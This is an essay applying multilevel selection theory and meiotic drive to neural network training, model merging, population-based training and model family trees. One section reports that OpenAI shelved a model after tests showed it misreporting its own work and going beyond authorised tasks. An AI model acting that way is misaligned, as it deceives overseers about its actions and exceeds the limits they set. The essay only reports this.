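A gene does not always spread by helping the body that carries it. In meiosis, the cell division that makes sperm and eggs, an animal with two versions of a gene normally puts each version into half of these cells. In meiotic drive, one version gets into more than half and can spread even if it harms its carrier. Some writers on AI have asked whether a circuit could do something similar during training.

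The best-known driver is the *t* haplotype of the house mouse, a large block of linked genes on chromosome 17 and the subject of Lewontin's example of selection at three levels. A male with one copy produces equal numbers of *t* sperm and normal sperm, according to *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element*, but the block works as a poison with an antidote. According to *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*, several genes in the block act early in sperm production, when their products can reach both kinds of sperm, and these products disrupt the movement of the sperm's tail. Another gene in the block partly restores this movement, but its product does not spread to normal sperm, so only *t* sperm benefit.

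*Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* measured the block's advantage by breeding carriers with normal mice. Carrier fathers passed the block to 89.7% of 175 offspring, while carrier mothers passed it to 51.8% of 203, which is consistent with an even chance. The block is harmful when two carriers mate, because mice with two copies die or are sterile. If the father transmits the block at the measured rate, about 45% of the embryos will have two copies. Carriers make up between 0% and about 30% of a population.

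When meiosis is fair, all the genes in a body get the same share of its sperm, so a gene can spread only by making the body or its relatives more successful, not by disabling rival genes. A shared loss has a similar effect without any special mechanism, because under gradient flow each weight changes only according to the slope of the whole network's loss. A circuit that disabled its neighbour would not grow as a result unless that lowered the loss.

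But meiosis also shuffles genes into new combinations, so over generations each gene works alongside many others. The *t* haplotype is largely unshuffled because reversed stretches of DNA hold its genes together, and it has accumulated harmful mutations. Gradient descent does not shuffle weights, and each weight's slope depends on the current values of all the other weights.

This lets a harmful circuit grow if it shares a weight with a useful one. Suppose that circuit 1 has strength *ab* and circuit 2 has strength *cb*, that all three weights equal 1, and that the loss rises by 1 per unit of circuit 1 and falls by 3 per unit of circuit 2. The formula for shared weights gives

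ds₁/dt = −(1 + 1) × 1 − 1 × (−3) = +1

Circuit 1 grows even though it is harmful, because it shares the weight *b* with circuit 2, which is useful enough to make *b* increase. The total loss still falls at a rate of 14, of which the weights *a*, *b* and *c* contribute 1, 4 and 9. The common-interest result is correct for the separate weights but not for overlapping circuits. In this case the harmful growth is temporary, because *a*, which only circuit 1 uses, is already falling.

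### Departures from exact gradient flow

Real updates have a finite size, so changes to different parts of a network can overshoot together and raise the loss, unless the steps are small enough. Suppose a network's output is the sum of two weights, both weights are 0, and the output should be 1. With squared error, the loss is 1 and its slope with respect to each weight is −2. A step size of 0.6 moves each weight to 1.2. Either change alone would lower the loss to 0.04, but the two together raise it to 1.96.

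Each update also measures the loss on only one batch of examples. If a weight's slope is +3 on 60% of batches and −2 on the rest, the average slope is +1, so the weight should fall. It will rise after 40% of the updates, but the falls outweigh the rises. Frank treats this variation as noise with an average of zero. Over many batches, this noise gives a harmful part no consistent advantage.

Momentum can keep a weight moving the wrong way for longer, because each update mixes the newest slope with the previous update. If the method keeps 90% of the previous update, and a slope that has long been constant suddenly reverses, the weight continues in its old direction for six more updates. Adam, a widely used training method, combines momentum with a rescaling of each weight's step. The common-interest result still holds under rescaling alone, because rescaling multiplies each slope by a positive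 number. Methods that mix the slopes of different weights, such as Newton's method, can lower the total loss while moving some weights uphill along their own slopes.

Weight decay can shrink a useful part of a network. In the two-circuit example, it made circuit 2 fade towards zero even though the fading by itself raised the loss. With weight decay, gradient flow reduces the sum of the loss and a penalty for large weights, so the parts' shared objective is that sum.

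Developers can also freeze some weights by leaving them out of the updates. A frozen part cannot change in a harmful direction, but one that is already harmful stays harmful, and the rest of the network adapts to it. Freezing can also help, as it did when Singh and colleagues froze the second layer of their network.

The most serious exceptions occur in reinforcement learning. The network makes many attempts at a task, each attempt earns a score called the reward, and the updates make whatever the network did in high-scoring attempts more likely. If a model solves a problem and includes an irrelevant phrase, the update makes both the solution and the phrase more likely. Such coincidences cancel out over enough varied attempts, because the phrase also appears in failures, but they may not cancel out over a few. If the phrase has no effect on the reward, training has no tendency to make it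 rare again once it has become common.

The network's behaviour also determines which attempts can be compared. Suppose a circuit suppresses a better approach so thoroughly that only one attempt in 1,000 uses it. About 90% of batches of 100 attempts will then contain no example of the better approach, and so no evidence against the circuit. Of the exceptions, this case is the closest to meiotic drive, because the circuit persists by interfering with the comparison that would weaken it. It still depends on sampling, since the exact slope of the average reward would include the rare attempts and weaken the circuit, though perhaps very slowly.

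In all of these exceptions, a part of the network raises the loss. A part can also lower the loss but harm what the developers wanted. Suppose that they want accurate answers but their score favours confident ones. A circuit that makes answers sound confident will grow even under exact gradient flow. This circuit improves the network's score, so it is not a counterpart of the *t* haplotype, which harms the mice that carry it. To remove the circuit, the developers would have to change the score. A circuit can also be harmful only on inputs that never occur in training. Those inputs contribute nothing to the gradient, so training does nothing to correct the harm.

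### Selection without copying

A defender of the selection view can reply that selection comes in degrees and that copying is not essential. Simplified forms of natural selection with very small mutations provably amount, on average, to gradient descent, and Frank reaches a similar conclusion from the Price equation. He starts with a population of networks whose weights differ slightly, and the better networks gain a larger share. The average weight then changes by the variance of the weights times the slope of fitness. As the population narrows to a single network, this slope becomes the ordinary gradient, and the step size replaces the variance.

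The earlier network, with a single weight of 2, an input of 2 and a right answer of 6, shows the correspondence between selection and gradient updates. If two networks with weights of 1.9 and 2.1 replace it, their losses are 4.84 and 3.24. If their relative fitnesses differ by as much as their losses do, the fitnesses are 0.2 and 1.8, and the average weight after one round of selection is 2.08. A single gradient update also moves the original network's weight from 2 to 2.08 when the step size is 0.01, which is the variance of the two weights.

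Frank places learning methods on a spectrum by how they gather information. Newton's method is at one end and uses only the current weights. Evolution strategies are at the other end and test a set of alternative networks, then move towards the better ones. Gradient descent on batches falls in between because it averages many slopes. Adam does too, because it uses the history of one network as a substitute for a population.

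This is a good answer to the objection about offspring, particularly since Godfrey-Smith allows variation to be biased towards improvement. If procedures with and without copying produce the same change, it seems arbitrary to call only one of them selection. But the answer does not make training an instance of MLS1. The individuals in Frank's population, which is imaginary in an actual run, are whole networks, while the particles in the MLS1 account must be circuits. His derivation therefore gives selection at only one level.

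Frank also sees a similarity to group selection in the look-ahead optimizer, which trains for several steps and then moves a stored copy of the weights part of the way towards the result. The resemblance is weak because only one trained network is available at each move, so there are no competing groups.

### Runs that pool their weights

A between-collective term becomes possible when several networks train separately and then contribute to a common set of weights. In model merging, developers usually train several copies of one model on different data or tasks and combine their weights, often by averaging. Some distributed training methods repeat this many times. In DiLoCo, which is designed for poorly connected computing centres, each copy starts from the same weights and trains on its own data for a while. The system then averages the changes, applies the average to the shared weights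 and begins another round. Horoi and colleagues point out that, with the simplest rule for applying the average, each round has the same mathematical form as a model merge.

A between-collective term requires several networks that differ in fitness. In Horoi and colleagues' formula, each of *R* copies contributes 1/*R* of the total change, so every copy has the same fitness and the covariance is zero. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026) gives the same equal weighting for a wider family of methods. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a uniform soup, the plain average of all the available models, where the covariance is zero for the same reason. It also describes a greedy soup, in which developers add a model only if it improves the average's performance on examples held back from training. A rejected model has a fitness of zero, so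 a greedy soup can have a between-collective term.

*UnlearningSoup* (2026) includes a method that also gives better models a larger share. The models are variants of one language model after training to remove particular knowledge, and each model's share of the average is its performance divided by the total performance. With invented figures for three models, and one weight as the trait:

| Model | Performance | Share of average | Relative fitness | Value of the weight |
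|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.6 | 1/3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.3 | 1/6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

A plain average would set the weight to 0.5. The performance-weighted average sets it to 0.6, so the between-collective term is +0.10. The method also applies a greedy test, and if that test rejects C, the shares of A and B become 0.6 and 0.4, the merged weight is 0.68, and the between-collective term rises to +0.18.

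The models are the collectives, and their individual weights are the particles. This is MLS1 because the three models contributed to a common pool, like biological groups that dissolve at the end of a season, and none of them founded the merged model. The models also directly affect the success of their weights, since the same value would get a larger share in A than in C. So 0.8 is not necessarily a better value than 0.2, because it may belong to a model that performs well for other reasons.

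The between-collective term can even be positive when nobody compares performance. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, describes a system that lets fast and slow copies train at their own pace and ignores copies that are offline. A copy's influence is proportional to

tokens processed × (tokens processed ÷ steps taken)

where tokens are words or pieces of words. Suppose that one copy takes 30 steps and another takes 10, with equally large batches. Their shares are then 75% and 25%. If a weight starts at 0.10 in both and reaches 0.16 in the fast copy and 0.12 in the slow one, a plain average would be 0.14, but the system's average is 0.15. Local training accounts for +0.04 of the rise and pooling for +0.01. The pooling term reflects the speed of the hardware rather than any advantage of the larger weight. It also appears only if the count for pooling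 begins after local training. At the start of the round the copies are identical, so treating the whole round as a single step makes the covariance zero again.

These averages give all the weights in a copy the same share, the counterpart of fair meiosis. TIES, another merging method that Horoi and colleagues tested, instead discards each copy's smallest changes, then averages only the remaining changes whose direction agrees with the weighted majority. It can therefore keep a large harmful change and discard a small useful one. Something like meiotic drive could then occur, although the rule alone is not evidence that it does. In a test with eight copies that each trained for 30 steps per round, TIES performed about as well as plain averaging when it discarded the least, and got worse as it discarded more. Iso-C, which evens out the strengths of the different directions in the copies' combined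 change and does not select among copies, did better than plain averaging.

Pooling also works only for networks that are similar enough. A circuit made of two weights has a strength of 1 if both are 1 or both are −1, but averaging the two versions gives weights of 0 and a strength of 0. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that averaging language models trained independently from the beginning gave close to random performance. Averaging worked in continued pre-training, where the models shared a starting point. Repeated pooling also restarts every copy from the same weights, so differences between copies cannot accumulate from one round to the next.

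## Models as units that reproduce

When developers average several networks, the result has no single parent. More often, developers train a new network from one whole existing network, which produces the kind of daughter network that MLS2 requires. Four common ways of choosing among models meet the conditions for MLS2 (variation, heredity and differences in the number of offspring) to different degrees.

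| What developers do | Variation | Heredity | Offspring models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best checkpoint of one run | Only between stages of one network | None | None |
| Pick the best of several runs and release it | Yes | None | None |
| Start the next runs from the chosen model | Yes | Through the copied weights | One or more for the chosen model, none for the rest |
| Copy good models over poor ones during training | Yes | Through the copied weights | New ones at every round of copying |

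### Choosing without descendants

Suppose a developer saves ten checkpoints during a run, finds that the seventh does best on examples held back from training, and discards the others. The checkpoints differ, and each developed from the one before, but they are all the same network at different stages of training. The seventh became the eighth through further training, so the two did not compete. The developer has chosen when to stop training rather than which of several networks to keep.

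Unlike a growing animal, though, a network in training can leave intact copies of its earlier states. If the developer later starts two new runs from the seventh checkpoint, that checkpoint has two daughters. A saved checkpoint becomes a parent only when somebody trains from it.

Developers also train several networks with different random starting weights, data or hyperparameters (settings that the gradient updates do not change, such as the step size) and release the best one. These networks are separate individuals that vary, and only some survive. If the next batch starts from new random weights, however, it inherits nothing from the winner, so this is culling in Godfrey-Smith's sense. For example, if ten runs average 65 and the best scores 70, the developers gain 5 points by choosing it, but the next ten runs will again average 65 if nothing else has changed.

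Some writers would still call it Darwinian. In *Induction, Popper, and machine learning*, Nielson and Elton (2021) define a Darwinian process as one that generates variants by any means, measures them and keeps the better ones over time. They deliberately drop the requirement of inheritance. One of their examples, taken from the philosopher Donald Campbell, is a single-celled paramecium that bumps into an obstacle and tries one direction after another until it finds a clear path. They describe deep learning as two such processes, with an outer loop that tries hyperparameters and an inner loop that follows the slope of the loss. The definition is consistent, but it also covers every search algorithm, including a chess program that compares possible moves, so it can't help decide whether a process is MLS2, which depends on offspring.

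Developers usually reuse the winning run's settings, data and code, so the next networks may well resemble the winner even though they share no weights with it. In that case, developers copy the recipe and use the network to test it. Frank describes a fully automatic version, in which each network in a population inherits its starting values and its learning rate. Each network trains for a fixed number of updates, and its final performance determines how much its inherited values contribute to the next generation. The program then discards the trained weights. This process meets Lewontin's conditions, with the recipes as the units that reproduce. A team that keeps some of a recipe and rewrites the rest fits this description much less clearly.

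### Branching from a chosen model

The case for MLS2 is much stronger when developers start new runs from the weights of the chosen model. Each daughter model begins as an exact copy and changes through fine-tuning, which is further training on new data. The following example uses invented numbers. A company has four candidate models, and the trait is the share of requests that a model refuses.

| Model | Requests refused | Daughters | Refused by each daughter |
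|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0 | |
| B | 20% | 0 | |
| C | 30% | 3 | 20%, 25%, 30% |
| D | 40% | 1 | 36% |

The average refusal rate rises from 25% to 27.75%. There are as many daughters as parents, so the relative fitness *Y* of each of the four models equals its number of daughters, which is 0, 0, 3 and 1 respectively. The covariance term of the MLS2 equation is (3 × 30 + 1 × 40)/4 − 25 = +7.5 points. C's daughters refuse 5 points less than C on average, and D's daughter refuses 4 points less than D. The transmission bias is therefore −(3 × 5 + 1 × 4)/4 = −4.75 points, and it contains the whole effect of the gradient updates. The developers might have picked C and D purely for their programming skill, without meaning to select a higher refusal rate.

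Selection among models requires variation as well as branching. If a company trains version 2 from version 1 and version 3 from version 2, with no rival candidates, it has a lineage without selection, because every model has exactly one daughter. If it instead always branches from a single winner, it must create new variation in every generation by training the daughters differently.

Heredity is harder to trace in distillation, where developers train one model on the outputs of another. The new model may have a different size and architecture, and it copies no weights. It can still qualify as offspring if it resembles the first model closely enough to meet Godfrey-Smith's loose standard for heredity. But developers can train one model on the outputs of three others and on a large amount of human writing. How much of the new model descends from each source is a matter of degree, while counting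 offspring requires a definite answer or at least a rule for sharing the credit. Biologists have such a rule for sexual reproduction, where each parent gets half.

### Population-based training

The clearest example of MLS2 in machine learning is a method that DeepMind researchers introduced almost a decade ago. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, combined gradient learning inside each network with copying between networks. The usual form of the method works as follows:

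1. The program starts a population of networks, each with its own random weights and hyperparameters.
2. Each network trains separately by gradient updates.
3. From time to time, the program measures how well each network performs.
4. If a network is in the bottom 20%, the program overwrites its weights and hyperparameters with those of a network drawn at random from the top 20%.
5. The program changes the copied hyperparameters, for example by multiplying each by 0.8 or 1.2, so that the copy will develop differently from its parent.
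6. Training continues, and at the end the program returns the best network.

Networks do not have to wait for one another, but each must train long enough between copies for the gradient updates to make a difference. In the translation experiments, the interval was 2,000 updates.

The offspring are easy to count. Suppose all 40 networks in a population go through a round of copying at the same time, and the program overwrites the bottom 8 with copies of the top 8. If a network that survives counts as its own descendant, the top 8 have two descendants each on average, the middle 24 have one each, and the bottom 8 have none. The covariance term for performance is 0.2 × (average of the top 8 − average of the bottom 8). If those averages are 80 and 30, copying raises the population's average by 10 points. The improvement from gradient updates between rounds is transmission bias.

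Frank also counts it as multilevel selection when clones of strong agents replace weak ones. He emphasises that each agent improves quickly, while copying between agents happens occasionally.

The two levels can also have different criteria. Gradient updates need a differentiable loss, but the score that determines copying can be anything the program can measure. In translation, for instance, the networks trained on an ordinary loss, while copying depended on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one.

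A small example in the paper shows that copying lets a lineage combine the improvements of two members, which picking the better of two finished runs could not do. Each member tries to bring two numbers from 0.9 to zero, where the score is at its maximum of 1.2. One member's updates can change only the first number, and the other's only the second. Separately, each brings one number to zero and ends with a score of about 0.4. When the weaker member copies the better one's numbers every four updates and slightly changes the direction of its own updates, they reach the maximum score.

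In the full experiments, Jaderberg and colleagues compared the method with the same number of networks trained without copying. For translation and image generation, they compared it with carefully tuned training schedules.

| Task | Networks | Without copying | With copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab, 15 levels (% of human score) | 40 | 93 | 106 |
| Atari, 4 games (% of human score) | 80 | 147 | 181 |
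| StarCraft II, 6 small games (% of human score) | 30 | 36 | 39 |
| English–German translation (BLEU) | 32 | 22.30 | 22.65 |
| Image generation (Inception score) | 45 | 6.45 | 6.89 |

The gains vary from slight to large, and these networks were tiny by today's standards. To test what had to be copied, the researchers ran smaller populations of 20 on four of the DeepMind Lab levels, copying only the hyperparameters, only the weights, or both.

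| Level | No copying | Hyperparameters only | Weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-match | 42.6 | 14.5 | 56.0 | 53.2 |
| Water maze | 27.9 | 33.2 | 34.6 | 36.8 |
| Horseshoe | 77.4 | 44.2 | 56.3 | 87.5 |
| Random-goal maze | 82.2 | 81.5 | 74.2 | 96.1 |

Copying both the weights and the settings that governed further training beat no copying on every level. Copying only the weights helped on two levels and hurt on two, so selection among networks was not reliably useful by itself. It worked best when the copies inherited both. Each method has only one figure per level, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

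Jaderberg and colleagues also drew family trees for a population of Atari-playing networks and one of image-generating networks. In both, every final network descended from the same initial network, although several other branches survived for a long time. Each copy has only one parent, so a founder's line can die out but no new founder can appear. Diversity therefore depends on the size of the population. In Ms. Pac-Man, a population of 10 scored slightly lower with copying than without it (5,509 against 5,635), while a population of 80 scored much higher (9,001 against 6,506).

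The method also favours networks that are ahead now over networks that would be ahead later. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) illustrates this problem using the learning rate, or step size. Good hand-tuned schedules often keep the rate high for much of the run before lowering it. Lowering it early tends to bring a quick gain, so networks with early reductions get copied, and the population can finish behind a single network with a good schedule. Natural selection also lacks foresight, whereas a human developer could avoid this mistake by waiting.

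### Family trees on Hugging Face

Outside such programs, developers copy and modify one another's models on a far larger scale. Many of the models on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to download, are modified versions of earlier ones. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses records of 1.86 million models from the site to trace which came from which.

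Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, has 146 descendants over five generations, including 18 children. Five of the children are fine-tuned versions, and the other 13 are quantizations, which store the same weights less precisely to save memory. Only two of the children, both fine-tuned, have children of their own. The model's fitness under MLS2 is therefore 18 or 5, depending on whether a quantization counts as a new model. Since quantizations rarely have offspring anywhere on the site, counting them measures a model's popularity better than its influence on later generations.

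Fitness differs enormously between models. The fine-tuning trees contain about 191,000 parent–child pairs and 120 million sibling pairs, so the average fine-tuned model has around 1,250 siblings. If every parent had ten children, it would have nine. A few models are the parents of a large share of the next generation.

To measure heredity, Laufer and colleagues compared the models' metadata, the labels on each model's page that give its licence, task, languages and so on. For their main measure, they counted the terms in two models' labels, gave more weight to rare terms, and calculated how similar the two mixes of terms were. They repeated the analysis with unweighted counts and with the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other. They also applied the measures to model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models. On all of these measures,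 models in the same family were more alike than models picked at random, and similarity fell with distance in the family tree.

This satisfies Godfrey-Smith's condition for heredity, but the test is easy to pass. A fine-tuned model usually does the same kind of task as its parent, while random pairs often combine models as different as an image generator and a translation model. The measures also cover only descriptions of the models, so they can miss large differences in behavior between models with identical labels, as well as inherited behavior that no label records.

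Siblings were more similar to each other than to their parent, which random mutation would not produce. Suppose a parent has 20 traits and each of its two children changes 4. If the children change different traits, each differs from the parent in 4 traits and from its sibling in 8. If they make the same change to 3 traits and each changes a different fourth trait, each still differs from the parent in 4 but from its sibling in only 2. Laufer and colleagues conclude that the changes are fast and mostly go in the same direction. Some of the similarity may arise because siblings' labels can all name the same parent and because fine-tuning software writes some model cards automatically. About 30% of derived models have cards with wording that suggests they were written automatically.

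Several traits changed in a consistent direction. The licence changed in 15% of 320,065 cases of inheritance, most often from restrictive company licences to permissive ones, sometimes apparently against the original terms. A single ordering of the 20 most common licences accounts for 84% of these changes. Children also listed fewer languages than their parents, with a strong drift towards English, and their model cards were about half as long. The task changed in 23% of cases, and 95% of those changes fit a single ordering of tasks.

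Laufer and colleagues suggest that these trends are responses to pressures from the market and from developers' habits. In the MLS2 equation, however, even a consistent difference between parent and child counts as transmission bias rather than selection. Permissive licences could spread because developers change the licence when they fine-tune a model, or because permissively licensed models have more children. Only the second would be selection among models, and measuring it requires comparing how many children models with different licences have. The trees are therefore good evidence of large differences in fitness and some evidence of heredity, but they do not yet show which traits selection favours.

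The fine-tuning analysis also leaves out merged models, which have two or more parents and are much rarer on the site. Laufer and colleagues compare merging to sexual reproduction.

### A model that OpenAI shelved

A model's success with customers is different from its number of descendants, and a recent decision by OpenAI may have made the two diverge. In late September 2026, the company dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and reporting its work.

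Under MLS2, a model's fitness depends on how many daughter models it has, so an unreleased model with one daughter is fitter than a released model with none. GPT-6.1 Astra might therefore have some fitness even though its launch was canceled. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI will investigate the problem while it continues to refine the underlying model, and that the work could help shape later versions of GPT-6. The thousands of identical copies of a released model that may run on a company's servers do not add to its fitness, because nobody trains new models from them. Making these copies is closer to a plant's growth than to its reproduction.

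Both reports draw on an earlier Wall Street Journal story, and the phrase "refining the underlying model" is ambiguous. OpenAI might train the same network further and release it later, which would be longer development rather than reproduction. It might start a new model from these weights, which would be a daughter. Or it might keep only the lessons and start a new model without these weights, which would end the line. GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore good evidence that a company can reject a model for release without discarding it, but only a possible example of an unreleased parent.

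If a failed model's weights do pass to a daughter, the release test has only kept the unwanted traits from customers for now. Removing them from the lineage depends on the further training. A test affects selection under MLS2 only if failing it reduces the number of models that developers build from the failed model.

### Selective breeding

One could object that all of this is breeding, because developers choose models deliberately, as farmers choose cattle, and nothing resembles a struggle for existence. Hammond and colleagues' comparison of such choices with natural selection would then be only a loose metaphor.

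The objection is right about who chooses, but MLS2 still applies because it is defined by what gets counted. A herd in which some cows have more calves than others has a covariance between trait and fitness whether a farmer or a hard winter caused it, and Godfrey-Smith sees no theoretical importance in the difference. The same equation describes AI cases that vary widely in how deliberate the selection is. A few people inside a company may choose the parent of its next model. On Hugging Face, thousands of developers each pick a model for their own purposes, and nobody plans the overall result. In population-based training, copying follows a fixed rule.

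Breeding differs from natural selection in ways that affect predictions. Developers can change their criteria quickly, so a covariance measured in one generation of models may be of little use for predicting the next. They can also train an unwanted trait out of a model, whereas a farmer would have to wait for a calf born without it. This increases the transmission bias, so selection explains less of the change in the trait.

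It is harder to say whether choosing among models is *multilevel* selection. If circuits do not reproduce, then only networks have offspring, and developers are selecting at one level, like a farmer who breeds cows without considering their cells. Selection does at least act directly on whole networks. Population-based training copies all of a network's weights or none, so a useless circuit spreads in a good network and disappears in a poor one. Because the circuit's spread depends on the network around it, the selection among networks is more than a cross-level by-product. Networks therefore qualify as collectives that reproduce, at least where developers branch from them or copy them. Their circuits also qualify as particles with a fitness of their own only if growth in strength counts as reproduction, which is disputed.

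## The two types as two descriptions of one process

The philosopher Bourrat (2024) argues in *Independence and the Levels of Selection* that MLS1 and MLS2 are usually one process that biologists describe in two ways. Asking which of the two developers' choices among models are assumes instead that they are different processes. Bourrat's argument is about organisms, but it also applies to networks that developers copy, though not to networks that they distil.

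### Why the two counts should agree in the long run

A collective consists only of its particles, so two collectives can differ only if their particles, or the arrangement of those particles, differ. Philosophers call this dependence supervenience. Bourrat compares a collective to a ball rolling down a hill, where the friction on the ball cannot be independent of the friction on all its atoms. He infers that a collective's success cannot be independent of its particles' success.

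Okasha had already answered a similar argument in his book. A collective's fitness has to depend on something about its particles, but in his view it need not depend on their fitness. For instance, the number of children a person has depends on what the person's cells do, but not on how many cells there are.

Bourrat replies that fitness means success in the long run, and that collectives cannot grow for ever. Suppose no collective can hold more than *N* particles. A lineage with *c* collectives then contains at least *c* particles and at most *N* × *c*. Over *t* generations, the growth rates of the two counts can therefore differ by at most

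ln *N* ÷ *t*

per generation, where ln is the natural logarithm. If the limit is 1,000 particles, the largest possible difference is 0.069 after 100 generations and 0.0069 after 1,000. So a type of particle cannot take over a population in the long run while the collectives it forms die out.

In *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* (2022), Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues proved that the two growth rates are equal in a broad class of population models. Collectives in these models can grow, shrink, die and release offspring, and the proof requires only that the distribution of their sizes eventually stabilizes.

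In the earlier example, group A led in individuals after three generations, with 108 descendants in a single group, while group B led in groups, with eight groups of 4. A limit on group size also eventually puts one type ahead on both counts. Suppose a group can hold at most 108. If A's group still never splits, it stops growing, and two generations later B leads in individuals (128 against 108) as well as groups. If A's group instead splits into full groups of 108 and its members keep tripling, six generations later A leads in groups (729 against 512) as well as individuals.

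The exception is a collective that can grow without limit. Bourrat and colleagues consider this unrealistic for organisms, but species may come closer to it. One species could gain members indefinitely without splitting, while another splits often and stays small. Even then, small species may die out more often, which would link the two counts again.

### Success over different periods

Biologists have nevertheless reported cases in which the two kinds of fitness seem to diverge. In experiments with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, evolved colonies persisted better than their ancestors over a full life cycle, but their cells had become less fit. The cell tests covered only part of the cycle because following every cell through all of it was practically impossible.

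Bourrat and colleagues describe three measures of a cell's fitness that are easy to confuse:

- its growth inside one colony, ignoring the births and deaths of colonies
- the growth it would have if it could not form colonies at all
- its growth through every event, both inside colonies and between them

Only the last of these has to equal the colony's fitness. The others can fall while the colony's fitness rises. In yeast that grows in clusters, for example, long cells pack together better than round ones, but round cells do better alone. Selection for successful clusters therefore produces cells that would do worse alone. Some biologists describe such changes as a transfer of fitness from cells to groups, but Bourrat and colleagues argue that no fitness is transferred.

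The same mismatch can easily arise with AI models. Suppose a circuit's strength grows a hundredfold during a training run, and the developers delete the network a week later. The circuit looks successful over the training run, while the network looks like a failure over the whole period, but the circuit also failed over that longer period.

### From one equation to the other

The link between the counts also appears in the Price equations. If we weight each offspring of groups A and B after one generation by one divided by the size of its daughter group, A's 12 offspring have a weight of 1/12 each and B's 8 have 1/4 each. The weights add up to 1 for A and 2 for B, so the weighted sum of particles equals the number of collectives, or daughter groups, that each produced.

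For the general case, assume that the parent collectives are equally large and that particles copy themselves exactly. Let *v*ₖⱼ be the total weight of a particle's offspring divided by the population average. The average of *v*ₖⱼ across a collective is then *Y*ₖ, its relative fitness under MLS2. The transmission bias of the MLS2 equation also becomes a covariance among particles:

*Y*ₖ Δ*Z*ₖ = Covₖ(*v*ₖⱼ, *z*ₖⱼ)

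Putting this into the MLS2 equation gives

ΔZ̄ = Cov(*Y*ₖ, *Z*ₖ) + E[Covₖ(*v*ₖⱼ, *z*ₖⱼ)]

This has the form of the MLS1 equation, with *v* in place of the ordinary particle fitness *w*. If all the daughter collectives are equally large, *v* equals *w* and the two equations are identical. Otherwise, write *v* = *w* + *d*, where *d* is the discrepancy and *D*ₖ is its average across a collective. The right-hand side is then the MLS1 expression plus two further terms:

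Cov(*D*ₖ, *Z*ₖ) + E[Covₖ(*d*ₖⱼ, *z*ₖⱼ)]

Bourrat's own derivation is more general. He assumes only that some measure of particle fitness matches the count of collectives, even if that measure is unknown, and he treats the discrepancy as measurement error. MLS2 then contains MLS1 plus terms that arise from measuring fitness in a different environment or over a different period.

But it isn't obvious that an offspring in a large group should count for less. If A's large group later splits into three, its members may contribute as much to later generations as B's. Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, addresses this by counting reproductive value, which is the expected genetic contribution to the distant future. A group's reproductive value is the sum of its members' values, so the total must be the same whether we add up daughter individuals or daughter groups.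 Gardner concludes that biologists can abolish the distinction between MLS1 and MLS2.

### Okasha's case for two processes

Okasha holds that MLS1 and MLS2 are causal processes that either occur or do not. In his *Reply to Sober and Waters* (2010), he insisted that "the difference is factual". For example, groups that dissolve every season have no daughter groups, however anyone describes them. He admitted in the same paper that a biologist's interests may determine which process to study.

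Okasha uses the distinction to explain how single cells evolved into many-celled organisms. His account has three stages, which biologists have illustrated with the volvocine algae, a group that includes single-celled species such as *Chlamydomonas* and many-celled ones such as *Volvox*. Comparing these species suggests how the change may have happened, although none of them is now changing from one form to the other.

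| Stage | What happens among the algae | Fitness of the colony |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Cells form groups, which predators eat less often | Equal to the average fitness of its cells |
| Integration | Colonies acquire a life cycle, and cells begin to specialise in maintenance or reproduction | Proportional to the average fitness of its cells |
| Completion | The division of labour is established, and colonies reproduce as wholes | No longer proportional to the fitness of its cells |

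Okasha describes the completed transition as a change from MLS1 to MLS2. The biologist Richard Michod, whose work Okasha builds on, goes further and holds that the cells' own fitness falls to zero while the colony's stays positive. Okasha considers that requirement too strict.

Bourrat accepts this sequence of events but explains the apparent separation differently. At first, counting cells is enough, because a colony's success follows simply from theirs. As the cells specialise, the relationship becomes harder to trace. By the end of the transition, the measure of cell fitness used at the start no longer predicts anything, because a cell now lives among specialised neighbours. A trait that helps a reproductive cell in *Volvox* might harm a cell living alone. A biologist could in principle work out a new measure of cell fitness for the final stage, but counting colonies is far easier and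 may be the only practical option.

Bourrat has the better argument about long-run fitness, since Okasha's reply about what collectives depend on does not answer the point about limited size. But whether collectives reproduce is still a matter of fact. Bourrat himself thinks the distinction between MLS1 and MLS2 is closely connected to that question, and that for most purposes biologists can safely treat the two as if they were separate processes.

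### Copied networks and distilled networks

Copying a network of fixed size copies every circuit in it, so here the two counts agree exactly. Suppose networks P and Q have five circuits each, and four of P's circuits and one of Q's store memorised answers. A program then replaces P with three copies of P and Q with one copy of Q, much as in population-based training.

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter networks | 3 | 1 |
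| Offspring circuits | 15 | 5 |
| Offspring per circuit | 3 | 1 |
| Relative fitness under MLS1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Relative fitness under MLS2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Memory circuits rise from 5 in 10 (50%) to 13 in 20 (65%). The average share per network also rises from 50% to 65%. In both equations the covariance between collectives is +0.15 and the other term is zero, so MLS1 and MLS2 give the same result here.

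Further training will change the copies and may form new circuits in them. But a network with a fixed number of weights can hold only a limited number of circuits, so the counts must still agree in the long run. If each unit of a circuit's strength counts as a particle, something other than the number of weights, such as weight decay, has to set the limit.

Distillation is different because it passes on no weights. Suppose networks R and S have ten circuits each. Developers distil R into three smaller networks with four circuits each and copy S once. R has three daughters and S has one, so R is fitter under MLS2. But R's circuits have no offspring, while each of S's has one, so S is fitter under MLS1.

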